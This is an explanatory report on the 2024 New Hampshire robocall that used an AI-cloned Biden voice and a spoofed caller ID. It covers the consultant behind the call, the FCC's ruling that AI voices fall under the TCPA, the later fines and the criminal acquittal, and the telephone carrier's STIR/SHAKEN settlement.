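# The 2024 New Hampshire Biden deepfake robocall and the Committee on House Administration

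## The call, the people behind it and the House committee

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters in the state received a recorded phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote on Tuesday. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid an acquaintance to generate the voice with AI software. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone and broadcast services, ruled that existing law on such calls covers AI voices. It later fined Kramer. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges. Members of the Committee on House Administration, the House committee with authority over federal elections, cited the call in their debate over AI rules for campaigns.

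The call was a robocall, a telephone call that plays an artificial or prerecorded voice, usually to many numbers at once. Campaigns often use robocalls, which are not inherently deceptive, but this one misled people about both who was speaking and who was calling. The voice was produced by voice cloning, the use of AI software to generate speech that sounds like a particular person. That made the recording a deepfake, which is an image, video or recording altered or generated to show someone saying or doing something they did not. The call also used spoofing, which means sending false caller ID information so that a call appears to come from someone else's number. A caller can use either technique without the other, and US law deals with them in separate statutes.

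The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the agency fined Kramer, includes the full text of the message. The message began with a reminder of Tuesday's primary and a complaint that Republicans had been pushing Democratic and nonpartisan voters to take part in the Republican primary. The voice then said "What a bunch of malarkey," a favorite phrase of Biden's. It told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. A final sentence, not in Biden's voice, gave a number to call to be removed from the list.

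Kramer's script falsely suggested, without quite stating it, that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in the general election. The suggestion came from the word "save" and a line about voting Democratic "when our votes count". The FCC read the passage as falsely representing that people could not vote in both.

### A primary without Biden on the ballot

New Hampshire traditionally holds the country's first presidential primary. For 2024, the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national governing body, gave that position to South Carolina at Biden's request. New Hampshire held its primary in January without the DNC's approval, and Biden did not campaign there or put his name on the ballot.

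Biden's supporters in the state organised a write-in campaign instead, asking Democrats to write his name on the ballot. One group behind it was Granite for America, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it works independently of the candidate). Its treasurer was Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The campaign relied on people turning out and going to the slight trouble of writing in a candidate who wasn't asking them to, so a fake message from Biden telling them not to bother could reduce the turnout it needed. Biden still won, with 63.8% of the vote. Dean Phillips, a congressman from Minnesota, came second with 19.7%.

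### Making and sending the call

Kramer owned a firm that specialised in get-out-the-vote work and had worked on campaigns for about twenty years. He had also tried voice cloning before the Biden call. In September 2023 he asked Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who did web and AI work on the side, to imitate Senator Lindsey Graham for an automated poll of Republican primary voters. The poll went to 300 people in South Carolina, according to the League of Women Voters' *Complaint* (2024) in the lawsuit that the civic organisation and three New Hampshire voters brought against Kramer and the companies that carried the Biden call. Kramer later claimed that Graham's familiar voice brought four times the response of a generic automated one.

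The Biden call took three days to arrange and send. On Friday 19 January Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, for a Sunday-night robocall to about 25,000 numbers. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed Carpenter a script. He told investigators that he wrote it himself and included "malarkey" because the word "gets people's attention". Carpenter ran the script through ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software, which reads typed words aloud in a chosen voice, and sent back two versions at 10:13.

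Carpenter said the work took under 20 minutes and cost $1, according to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 the same day in two Venmo transfers. Carpenter said he thought Kramer was working for Biden. He recalled a pitch about saving the candidate a trip to the recording studio, according to the Associated Press' *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024).

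Kramer then needed a number to show on people's phones. He wanted one with a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and one that belonged to someone connected with the write-in campaign. He looked up the super PAC's filings with the Federal Election Commission, the agency that oversees campaign finance, and found the treasurer's name and number. The FCC did not name her in its order, but Ramer and Swenson (2024), in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*, identified her as Sullivan. The number was her personal mobile, and the caller ID showed her spouse's name because the account was in that name.

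On Saturday Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting a list of names and numbers, in a file whose title referred to Democratic voters in the February 2020 presidential primary. He asked for the calls to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening and for the recording to play both to people who picked up and to answering machines. He sent the recording half an hour later and Sullivan's number the next day. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added the closing sentence that told people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday it had placed 9,581 calls.

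That count comes from Life Corp.'s answer to an FCC subpoena and should replace the less precise figures that circulated earlier. Much of the press coverage gave a range of 5,000 to 25,000, an estimate by the call-monitoring service Nomorobo that appeared in the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Kramer said there were 5,000 recipients.

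Voice Broadcasting took Kramer's order for the calls and used the equipment and services of Life Corp., a Texas company under the same ownership and control. Life Corp. passed the calls to telephone companies. Lingo Telecom was the originating provider, the first telephone company in a call's path, for some of the calls. Kramer said that neither Carpenter nor the company that sent out the calls knew what he was doing.

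### How the call came to light

Sullivan heard about the robocall almost at once, when a man phoned at about 6:17 p.m. to ask about a political call from her number. She dismissed it. By 8 p.m., while she was out to dinner, ten more calls had come in from unfamiliar numbers. When she called one back, a woman told her that President Biden had called and that she wanted to be taken off the list. Sullivan spent that night and the next day trying to correct the message, and on Monday morning she reported it to the state attorney general's office. NBC News ran the story the same day.

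Investigators traced the calls through the Industry Traceback Group, a telephone-industry body that follows a suspect call back from carrier to carrier until it reaches the source. On 6 February the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office announced that the tracebacks had led to Lingo and Life Corp., but would not say whether anyone had directed Life Corp. The public did not learn Kramer's name until 23 February, after Carpenter heard about a criminal investigation, became nervous and took his texts, call logs and payment records to NBC News.

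### Kramer's explanation

Kramer took responsibility within three days. He told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, that he had meant to warn the country about AI in politics, not to influence the primary. He said that campaigns and super PACs were getting ready to misuse the technology, that regulators were slow, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. He chose the Sunday before a Tuesday primary because even people who ignore politics would be paying some attention. By his own estimate, he spent about $500 and got $5 million worth of media coverage. He gave a jury much the same account in June 2025 and testified that he was confident he had broken no law, according to the Associated Press' *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden says he has no regrets* (2025).

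Part of the evidence fits this story. Kramer told investigators that he picked Sullivan for her media contacts and because he knew she "would blow it up". If he had wanted only to keep Democrats at home without drawing attention, he would have had little reason to send the complaints to the person best placed to publicize them.

Kramer's conduct after the robocall drew attention fits much less well with his claim that he planned it as a demonstration. On Monday morning he texted Carpenter a link to an article about the call with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter says Kramer also told him the call could not be traced because it was spoofed, and asked him to delete their emails, which Carpenter says he did. The FCC noted that Kramer then stayed silent for weeks while the story was widely reported. Kramer replied that he had planned to speak after the South Carolina primary on 24 February, but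 Carpenter went public the day before it. That could explain his silence, but not a request to delete emails that would have been his best evidence of a planned demonstration. The only evidence of that request is Carpenter's word, and he had his own reasons to distance himself from Kramer, but a screenshot of the text message survives.

The League of Women Voters also treated the payment through Kramer's father as concealment. The payment is weaker evidence because Kramer told investigators that his father routinely kept track of such payments for the business.

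In any case, Kramer's explanation gives his reason for wanting to fool people. He still wanted to fool them, because a warning of this kind works only if many of those who answer believe they are hearing the president.

Kramer's other client that winter, Phillips's campaign against Biden, also drew suspicion. It paid his firm $259,946 in December and January. The campaign said the money was for getting Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, work that included a robocall in Phillips's own voice. Kramer said the campaign knew nothing of the Biden call. Phillips called the alleged conduct despicable, and NBC News had seen no evidence that the campaign directed the Biden call.

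### Whether it kept anyone from voting

No published study appears to have measured the call's effect on turnout. Kramer denied that it had any, pointing to Biden's wide margin. The call could not have changed the winner, because Biden finished almost 55,000 votes ahead of Phillips and Voice Broadcasting placed fewer than 10,000 calls. But the margin does not show how many people, if any, stayed home because of the call.

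There are only a handful of individual accounts of how recipients reacted. The three voters who sued alongside the League all realised that the call was fake, and all of them voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). They were hardly typical recipients, since one chaired her local Democratic committee and another was a long-standing League member. The voice sounded right to them, but the advice not to vote gave the call away. Gail Huntley, another recipient, at first thought that the voice was Biden's and that someone was using his words out of context. She later decided the call was a fraud. The woman Sullivan rang back also thought she had heard from the president. The cloned voice therefore convinced some people, at least for a while, but none of these accounts identifies a voter who stayed home because of it.

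### The Committee on House Administration

The Committee on House Administration is the US House of Representatives committee responsible for federal elections. It also oversees bodies including the Library of Congress, the Smithsonian Institution and the Capitol Police, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Steil to chair Committee on House Administration*. On elections, it can hold hearings, draft bills and send them to the full House, and question the officials and agencies that run elections or enforce the rules. It cannot prosecute anyone or impose a fine. In this case, only the Justice Department or the state of New Hampshire could prosecute, and only the FCC could impose fines for spoofing. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat and the committee's ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), therefore responded to the call by writing to the Attorney General, as reported in Axios'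 *Top House Democrat seeks DOJ probe of AI-generated Biden robocalls*. The chairman, Wisconsin Republican Bryan Steil, took over in 2023 and made oversight of federal elections a priority, holding a series of hearings on it, according to Roll Call's *Election oversight dominates, divides House Administration* (2024). Steil largely controlled which hearings the committee held and which bills it took up. Morelle could introduce bills, write letters and question witnesses, but he needed Republican cooperation to move anything through the committee.

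## What counts as an artificial voice: the FCC ruling of February 2024

On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the New Hampshire call, the FCC published a declaratory ruling on AI voices in phone calls. A declaratory ruling is an agency's formal statement of how an existing law applies, not a new rule. This one concerned the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, which restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The commissioners had adopted the ruling unanimously on 2 February, and it took effect on release.

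*What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the two TCPA provisions that matter for a call like Kramer's. One restricts artificial or prerecorded voice calls to cellphones, and the other restricts using such a voice to deliver a message to home lines. Neither applies in an emergency or if the person called has given prior express consent, and the FCC may exempt some other calls. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice", but it joined the terms with "or", so a call needs to fit only one of them.

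### The FCC's reasoning

On 16 November 2023, about two months before the New Hampshire call, the FCC opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls. It said that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing restriction and asked for comments. Attorneys general from 26 states replied on 16 January 2024, five days before the call, that any AI technology that generates a human voice should count as an artificial voice. The call may well have sped up the ruling. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) thought the agency had moved quickly partly because of recent events. The main text of the ruling does not mention New Hampshire, but a footnote cites a news report about the call as one example of harm, and Commissioner Geoffrey Starks discussed the call in a separate statement.

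In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that voice cloning artificially simulates a human voice and that the resulting messages are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". On that reading, the voice is artificial whether the software copies a real person or invents a new voice. The FCC cited *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound that AI originates. The agency also concluded that an AI system that plays recorded messages is using a "prerecorded" voice.

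The FCC also concluded that the TCPA covers calls in which AI talks with the person who answers. A company might argue that such an AI is equivalent to a live operator, and that the TCPA does not restrict calls by live operators. To address that argument, the FCC applied the reasoning of its 2020 Soundboard ruling, which held that a call using recorded clips is still covered when a human agent listens and chooses which clips to play.

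The FCC also considered the purpose of the law. Congress had found in 1991 that people regard automated calls as a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, regardless of the message or the caller. The FCC accepted that some AI calls deceive nobody and annoy few people, but said that consumers should still be able to choose whether to receive them. No one who commented in the inquiry opposed the FCC's conclusions.

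### Conditions, not a ban

The FCC's ruling put AI-generated voices in robocalls under the conditions that already applied to other artificial and recorded voices. The agency's press release overstated this by announcing that such voices were now illegal, and many people repeated the claim. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC at the time, was more accurate in her own statement, which said the calls are illegal unless the caller has prior express consent. Squire Patton Boggs made the same correction and added that a company needs no consent to write its text messages with AI.

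The main condition is consent, which the FCC's rules require in writing for advertising and telemarketing. The message must also begin by stating clearly who is responsible for the call. Messages that advertise or sell something must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

The ruling does not require a caller to reveal that the voice is artificial. The FCC proposed such a requirement later in 2024, and political consultants objected. One group argued that a voter might hang up during the disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. The comment period ran until late October, too late for a rule to take effect before that year's election.

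### Which calls the law reaches

The TCPA forbids a campaign from sending an AI-voiced message to the cellphone of someone who never agreed to receive it, whether the message is true or false. The FCC exempts some cellphone calls from the consent requirement. eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, the government's online text of the rule as of July 2026, lists them: package notices, certain bank alerts, certain healthcare messages and calls to set up billing for prisoners' collect calls, but not political calls. A candidate who cloned his own voice to remind supporters to vote would need their consent, just as Kramer needed consent for his calls.

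By contrast, a non-commercial caller may make up to three artificial-voice calls to a home landline in any 30-day period without consent, provided the caller honors requests to stop. The FCC first exempted these calls in 1992. It explained in a notice that it added the limits to satisfy the TRACED Act, a later anti-robocall law, which requires each exemption to specify who may call, whom they may call and how often. Robert Weissman, the president of the consumer group Public Citizen, pointed to this gap when the ruling came out. In the group's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, he welcomed the decision but warned that the TCPA applies "only in limited measure to election-related calls".

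The exemption does leave a gap, but Kramer's call probably did not qualify. The identification rule covers exempt calls too, and the message never named Kramer. The exemption also requires callers to honor requests to stop, which the message directed to Sullivan instead of Kramer. A more careful caller could have cloned the same voice, given a real name and a working opt-out number, and reached thousands of landlines without anyone's consent. The TCPA would not have prohibited this, although other laws on deceiving voters might have.

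The TCPA's rule on artificial and prerecorded voices has little to do with deception. If a comedian records an impression of Biden and a company plays the recording to voters, the voice is prerecorded and the usual conditions apply. If the comedian phones voters and does the impression live, the voice is neither artificial nor prerecorded, and this part of the TCPA does not apply. The cellphone provision separately restricts calls from automatic dialing systems, and spoofing laws also cover live callers. The FCC did not address calls in which a person speaks live through software that turns their voice into Biden's. The live speaker is a reason not to treat the voice as artificial, but the software artificially simulates someone else's voice, which is a reason to treat it as artificial.

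The statute does not cover television and online advertisements because they are not phone calls. It may not cover a video sent to a phone either. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on 13 January 2026 on a text message that carried a video with a recorded voice. The court held that the text was a "call", but that sending a video the recipient must choose to play is not starting a call with a prerecorded voice, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are "Calls" Under the TCPA*. A campaign that texted a deepfake video of Biden could rely on that decision in the western states.

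### What it added for the New Hampshire call

The ruling added little for the Biden call itself. The message was a prerecorded voice in the ordinary sense, and the law would have treated it the same way if a human had spoken it.

The FCC had already used the TCPA against election robocalls. In 2023 it fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman $5,134,000 for calls they made during the 2020 campaign. The calls falsely warned people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could expose them to arrest and debt collection, as ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) recounts. When the FCC fined Kramer, it relied on the law against spoofing, so it did not need the new ruling.

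The ruling matters more for calls that don't use a recording. An AI agent that generates its replies during the call plays no fixed message, so a lawyer could argue that nothing about it is prerecorded. The TCPA would then cover the call only if the voice counts as "artificial", and the FCC has now said that AI-generated voices do. Rosenworcel and Starks also expected the ruling to help state attorneys general, who can sue under the TCPA and would no longer have to argue from scratch that these voices are covered.

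### How firm the ruling is after *McLaughlin*

That last advantage shrank in 2025. Until then, appeals courts in much of the country had held that trial judges must accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court decided otherwise, by six votes to three, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about faxed advertisements. Federal trial courts hearing civil enforcement cases must now interpret the statute themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. A judge who disagrees with the FCC decides only whether the defendant in that case is liable and does not strike down the agency's order, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025) explains.

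Courts have used this freedom to reject other FCC interpretations. The Fifth Circuit rejected the FCC's requirement of written consent for telemarketing robocalls because the statute asks only for consent, and a federal court in Maryland agreed in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit disagreed with the FCC on text messages, though the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the decision does not affect claims over artificial and prerecorded voices. Another firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, says defendants can now challenge the AI voice ruling, among other FCC interpretations.

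Such a challenge looks weak. The written-consent rule failed because the FCC had added a requirement that is not in the statute, whereas the AI ruling interprets the statute's own word, "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), a post on a blog for lawyers in this field, says one could plausibly argue that a conversational AI is not "prerecorded", but that there is no viable argument that an AI-generated call is not "artificial". Even if a court rejected the FCC's reading of "artificial", the statute would still cover a recording like the Biden message as "prerecorded".

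The exemptions are easier to change, because Congress gave the FCC the power to grant them. The agency could leave its 2024 ruling in place and still excuse political callers from asking for consent.

### The Club for Growth petition

On 31 August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, asked the FCC to let any caller make non-commercial political calls to cellphones with an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, without prior express consent. The FCC put the request out for comment four days later in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), with final replies due on 19 October, about two weeks before the midterm elections.

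In return, the group proposes the conditions that already apply to landline calls. A caller could make no more than three calls to a line in 30 days, and would have to provide an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The calls would have to be free for the recipient.

The group argues that the present rules are outdated and chill political speech. It says AI callers would help campaigns reach more voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, asked why the FCC should treat political speech, which the First Amendment protects, less generously than calls about packages, bank accounts and doctors' appointments.

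The comparison with landlines is the stronger part of this case. It is hard to explain why a voter may receive an unrequested recorded message on a landline but not on a mobile, except that people carry their mobiles everywhere. The comparison with package notices is weaker, because campaigns would be calling people who had asked them for nothing. The FCC lets delivery companies notify only the person expecting the package, and lets banks call only numbers their customers provided.

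The group also objects to the word "robocalls". It told Shepardson (2026), in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*, that a human dials each number before an AI agent takes over the interview. That might matter to whether the equipment counts as an automatic dialing system, but the restriction on artificial voices does not depend on who dials, and the FCC's Soundboard reasoning runs against the argument. If human dialing were enough, the group would not need the exemption. (Shepardson's report also attributes to the group's petition a line about a "perfunctory human being" who clicks "send" on thousands of texts. The line comes from a separate petition by Joe Shields, which the FCC put out for comment in the same notice.)

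Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three sitting commissioners, opposes the request. She supported the 2024 ruling and wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2024) that AI brings both risks and ways to combat robocalls. In October 2026 she told the Associated Press that the exemption would cause "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", and she objected to changing the rules while people were deciding how to vote.

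Consumer and civil rights groups raised similar objections. The National Consumer Law Center warned of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes that mimic familiar voices (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). Common Cause, Public Citizen and others told the FCC that the calls would enrage much of the public. The privacy group EPIC argued that unwanted political calls are just as disruptive as other unwanted calls, and that the calls the exemption would cover have no workable definition.

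Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued more narrowly that the FCC would be giving up a major deterrent, though he acknowledged that some state and federal laws would still forbid deceptive election messages. That seems right. Kramer's call would still have been unlawful under the exemption because it was spoofed and did not identify him. But the consent requirement lets regulators act against an unrequested AI call without first proving that it misled anyone, and the exemption would remove that power for political calls to cellphones.

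The FCC did not comment on the petition to the Associated Press, and a spokesman for its Republican chairman, Brendan Carr, declined to comment immediately to Reuters. The agency could have ruled as early as late October, but it does not appear to have done so before the 3 November election or in the month since. The consent requirement for political calls to cellphones still stands.

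## Who was held responsible: the consultant and the telephone carrier

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of 22 criminal charges in June 2025, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had received the call. As of December 2025, he was refusing to pay either the fine or the judgment, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Lingo, the originating provider for many of the calls, settled with the FCC for $1 million.

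### The FCC's case against Kramer

The FCC charged Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids spoofing caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The violation was displaying Sullivan's number, not cloning Biden's voice. Kramer would have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist. If he had played the AI recording from his own number, this law would not have applied, though the TCPA's consent rules would have.

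The FCC first had to show that Kramer knowingly caused the caller ID to display misleading or inaccurate information. His emails and his interview with investigators established that he gave Voice Broadcasting the number and told the company to use it. The FCC's rule covers anyone who causes false caller ID "directly, or indirectly", so it applied to Kramer even though someone else placed the calls. The number was inaccurate because it wasn't his, and misleading because the local area code and Sullivan's standing among New Hampshire Democrats made the message more believable.

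Establishing intent took more argument. Fraud traditionally has five elements: a false statement, materiality, knowledge that the statement is false, intent to deceive, and someone's reliance on the statement. The FCC requires only the first four in spoofing cases, so it did not have to show that anyone stayed home because of the call. It identified three falsehoods: that Biden had recorded the message, that people could not vote in both the primary and the general election, and that calling Sullivan's number would take them off the list. Kramer could have disputed the second, because his script only hinted at it, but he had no obvious answer to the other two.

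The FCC also found that Kramer intended to harm both the voters and Sullivan. It has long treated return calls to the real owner of a spoofed number as a harm under the Act. Kramer had told investigators that he expected automated calls to draw responses, and his remark that Sullivan "would blow it up" shows that he expected her to become involved. The FCC gave him no credit for his claim that the call was a warning. He had also publicly claimed that the calls were justified, which the FCC cited as a sign that he felt no remorse.

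The FCC still treated the AI voice as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive people and as one reason for a larger fine.

### How the fine reached $6 million

The FCC could have charged up to $14,067 for each spoofed call. It started from $1,000, its usual figure in mass-spoofing cases, and doubled that because it found the misconduct intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. Its staff had checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each displayed Sullivan's number, and the FCC charged only for those:

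3,000 calls × $2,000 = $6,000,000

At the same rate, a fine for all 9,581 calls would have cost Kramer about $19.2 million. The FCC used a sample because checking every call can take a long time, and a sample can still produce a fine large enough to punish and deter.

When the FCC proposed the fine in May 2024, Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the notice, but he never answered the charges. The FCC then imposed the full amount.

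Commissioner Nathan Simington, a Republican, dissented without a statement. He had approved the proposed fine in May (FCC, 2024), so he probably did not object to the case itself. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud without a jury trial. Simington then said he would dissent from every FCC fine until the agency worked out what power it still had, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024). Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC's Forfeitures* reports that he dissented on the same ground from penalties for pirate radio and for a ham radio operator's interference with first responders.

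### Whether Kramer has to pay

On 4 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) that the FCC may issue a forfeiture order (its term for a civil fine) without a jury. AT&T and Verizon had challenged penalties of about $57 million and $47 million for mishandling customers' location data, arguing that the FCC had denied them a jury. The Court ruled for the FCC because a forfeiture order does not oblige anyone to pay, and this reasoning helps people who have not paid.

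The recipient can ignore the fine. The Justice Department may then sue within five years, and it must prove the case from scratch, before a jury if the recipient wants one. The FCC's factual findings carry no weight at that trial. Until a court orders payment, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot use it against the recipient in other proceedings.

Kramer's fine therefore remains valid, but for now it only allows the Justice Department to sue him. The department has until about the end of September 2029 and does not appear to have done so. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay, although some will still worry about their reputations and the cost of a trial. A political consultant has less reason than a phone company to care about his standing with the FCC. When the agency fined Kramer, Rosenworcel warned people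 who make such calls that "we will find you and you will pay", but the FCC has not yet collected the money from him.

### The criminal trial

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer in several counties, and the courts combined the cases into one trial in Belknap County Superior Court, according to New England Public Media's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. He faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year in jail.

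To convict Kramer of voter suppression, prosecutors had to prove that he knowingly tried to deter people from voting by using deceptive or misleading information. They argued that the message suggested that anyone who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire Jury Acquits Consultant Behind AI Robocalls Mimicking Biden* (2025). Ramer reports in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* that Assistant Attorney General Brendan O'Donnell called the robocall "a brazen attack on the integrity" of the primary in his opening statement.

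Kramer admitted that he had arranged the call. His main defense was that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the DNC had not approved, was a meaningless straw poll. Before the trial, prosecutors tried to keep this argument from the jury, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025). The judge ruled that New Hampshire had lawfully held its primary but let jurors consider the DNC's actions and Kramer's intent, the Associated Press reported. The defense called the state's top election official to testify about the primary, according to Litterst, in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial*.

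Kramer also took the stand and said he had not been trying to influence an election because he did not consider the primary a real one. He called the robocall "my one good deed this year", according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*. The DNC had threatened not to seat New Hampshire's delegates at the national convention. It later dropped the threat, but Kramer argued that voters were disenfranchised when the calls went out.

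On the impersonation counts, the defense pointed out that the message never named Biden and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary, CBS News reported.

The straw-poll argument is legally weak because the state ran the primary, people voted in it, and the judge had ruled it lawful. The argument may have worked better on intent, since a man who thinks a vote doesn't count may not believe he is taking anything from voters. But Kramer's script urged people to skip the primary, and he sent it to those he thought likely to vote.

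The argument about Biden's candidacy was stronger, because he was running for president but had not entered this primary. The missing name is a weak defense, because Kramer had chosen the voice and the word "malarkey" so that listeners would know who was supposed to be speaking.

On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Juries do not explain acquittals, so it is unclear which arguments persuaded the jurors.

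### How the fine and the acquittal can both stand

The jury had to decide whether Kramer had broken New Hampshire's election laws, while the FCC had to decide whether he had falsified caller ID. His trial defenses would not have helped him much with the FCC, because the calls falsely displayed Sullivan's number and she received unwanted calls whether or not the DNC recognised the primary.

The standard of proof also differed. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. In the League of Women Voters' lawsuit, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted that an acquittal does not block civil claims under different laws with a lower standard. An acquittal means that prosecutors failed to prove their case and does not establish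 that the defendant did nothing wrong.

The acquittal is stronger than the findings against Kramer in one respect, because the jury heard both sides. He did not answer the FCC and never appeared in the civil case. The FCC's findings about the phone number are still solid, because they rest largely on his own emails and admissions. Its finding that he meant to defraud voters is less secure. A defense lawyer would have disputed it, and one probably will if the Justice Department ever sues for the $6 million.

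### What Lingo vouched for

The case against Lingo concerned STIR/SHAKEN, a caller ID authentication system meant to make spoofing harder and named after two sets of technical standards. Federal rules required phone companies to adopt it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, with some exceptions that did not apply to Lingo.

The originating provider attaches a digitally signed record to each call, stating what it knows about the caller and the number. The record travels with the call. The phone company at the other end checks the signature and uses the record, along with other information, to help protect its customers from unwanted and illegal calls. The originating provider gives each call one of three ratings, known as attestation levels:

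| Level | What the originating provider vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number displayed |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad |

Lingo gave an A-level attestation to all 3,978 Biden calls that the FCC attributed to it, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). A B-level attestation would have been accurate, because Lingo knew its customer, Life Corp., but neither Life Corp. nor Kramer had any right to use Sullivan's number.

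Lingo gave two explanations for the calls' A rating. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" assigned it. In March it said the rating followed company policy, because Life Corp. had promised to identify its own customers and verify their numbers. That promise was a one-page, check-the-box form from July 2021. The FCC said it was unclear which explanation was true, and that Lingo had broken the rules either way. A provider cannot meet its duty to verify numbers by getting a customer to sign a blanket promise.

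The number of calls Lingo had carried was also unclear. Shortly before the FCC published its notice in May, Lingo disclosed that it had given A-level attestations to 13,235 calls showing Sullivan's number, more than the 9,581 calls Life Corp. had reported in total. The FCC had no time to check the new figure, so it based the proposed fine on 2,000 calls it had verified, at $1,000 each, for a total of $2 million.

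It is hard to know how much difference a B rating would have made. The A rating made other phone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious, but a lower rating would not have automatically stopped the calls. The FCC was inconsistent about how much proper checks on customers would have helped. It said in one passage that they "could have potentially limited" the damage, which is easier to defend than its claim in another that they would likely have exposed the hoax.

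Lingo told the court in the League's lawsuit that it was a victim of the scheme and not a participant, according to Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer*. The FCC had not accused Lingo of helping to make the recording or knowing what it said, and nothing suggests that it did either. Attestation concerns the caller's right to use a number, so Lingo would have broken the same rule if the calls had carried a genuine message from Biden.

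### The Lingo settlement

Under the terms in the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo agreed on 21 August 2024 to pay $1 million, half the proposed fine, in four instalments over a year. It admitted only the basic facts about how it had rated the calls, and only for the purposes of FCC civil enforcement. By then it described the rating as a considered decision based on Life Corp.'s promise, its own past research into the company and 16 years of the company's calling patterns. It acknowledged that it had done nothing more to check whether Life Corp.'s customers could use Sullivan's number.

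The new operating rules may matter more than the money. Lingo may now give an A only when it assigned the number to the caller itself, which rules out the practice that let the Biden calls through. It must also:

- collect records confirming the identity, address and line of business of customers who buy the kind of connection Life Corp. used
- confirm that those customers have no adverse rulings against them over robocalls
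- check that phone companies sending it calls have responded to traceback requests
- refuse payment in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying calls

Lingo also had to appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and report regularly to the FCC. Those obligations last three years, until August 2027, and the FCC can extend them by a year for each violation.

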